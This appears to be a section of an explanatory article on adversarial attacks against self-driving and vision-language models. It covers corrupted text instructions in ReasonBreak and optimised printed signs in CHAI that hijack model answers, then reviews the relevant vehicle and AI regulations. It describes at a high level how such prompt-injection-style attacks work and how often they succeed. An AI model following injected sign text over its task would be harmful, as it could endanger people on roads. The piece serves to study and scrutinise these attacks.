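### Words as an attack

Some planners also take written input. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, two Nvidia driving models that write a short line of reasoning along with each path. The tests left the images unchanged and corrupted the text instructions with odd capitals, scrambled words and wrong characters.

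Their way of measuring success would suit image attacks too. Even an unattacked car drifts away from the recorded drive in a closed-loop simulation, so they subtract that drift:

excess error = attacked car's distance from the recorded position − unattacked car's distance from it

If the attacked car is 3 metres off and the unattacked car is 2 metres off, the excess is 1 metre. An attack succeeds if the average excess over consecutive steps passes a threshold. Subtracting one clean run can't remove all the chance variation, because two clean runs may also differ. Scoring a second clean run as if it were attacked would show how often chance alone produces a success.

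In 50 closed-loop clips, the attack changed the path in 72% with Alpamayo 1 and 48% with Alpamayo 1.5. In 195 open-loop samples, the success rates were only 34% and 12%, even though the attacker could try up to 100 corruptions per sample. The two tests define success differently, but small errors that build up over a drive would produce higher rates in the closed-loop test.

Far fewer clips ended in a crash than in a changed path. With Alpamayo 1, successful attacks added about three or four collisions. Alpamayo 1.5 left the road so often without an attack that some corrupted runs did better than the clean ones. The chance of harm is therefore much lower than the 72% success rate in changing the path.

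An attacker can instead put misleading words on a sign in front of the camera. *CHAI* (2025) uses an optimizer to choose the wording and colours of signs so that vision-language models, which process both images and text, give a particular answer. The attacker can query the model but not see inside it. In the driving test, GPT-4o or the open model InternVL chose an action based on still images. The figures below are for images that the optimizer hadn't used, and for photographs taken by a small robot car with another vehicle in its way.

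| Test and model | Attacker's answer without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Driving images, GPT-4o | 2% | 82% |
| Driving images, InternVL | 33% | 51% |
| Robot car, sign on obstacle, GPT-4o | 4% | 88% |
| Robot car, sign on obstacle, InternVL | 17% | 54% |

In the control images, which had no sign, InternVL already gave the attacker's answer a third of the time, so the sign changed about 27% of the remaining answers. With the same correction, the figure for GPT-4o is still 82%. A control sign with harmless wording would have separated the effect of the message from the effect of a large new object.

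In the driving test covered by The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, a model answered "turn left" to a set of still images. No car turned, although the article presents the results as a car steered towards pedestrians. The rates for the robot car are also percentages of photographs. The only closed-loop result is for a simulated drone. It always landed on the safe roof when there was no sign, but landed on the dangerous one in 92% of runs with a sign that read "Safe to land".

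Both vision-language models were general-purpose and had no special training for driving. Alpamayo 1 largely ignored malicious instructions when they were spelled correctly, so a model trained for driving may be less likely to follow such instructions. But Teymoorianfard and colleagues gave the instructions as text and didn't test signs in the camera's view.

### What regulators ask for

No major vehicle regulation sets a pass mark for resistance to adversarial patterns. UN Regulation No. 155, which applies in the EU, Japan and elsewhere, requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks and test their protections before a new type of vehicle gets approval. Its list of threats includes false satellite-positioning messages but doesn't name printed patterns. Manufacturers can cover such patterns in their own risk assessments. ISO/SAE 21434, the main standard for vehicle cybersecurity engineering,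 gives a process for these assessments but doesn't prescribe particular tests.

ISO 21448 covers hazards from sensors and algorithms that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. It would apply to a detector that misses a faded stop sign, but not to one that misses a deliberately altered sign, because it excludes cybersecurity threats. The same weakness in a detector can therefore fall under different standards depending on whether someone caused the failure on purpose.

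The EU's AI Act names adversarial examples in its security requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements don't apply directly to cars, which come under separate vehicle law, but the European Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The closest US equivalent is the 2022 cybersecurity guidance from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, which asks manufacturers to consider altered road signs and inputs that trigger false positives in machine learning. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't specify a test.
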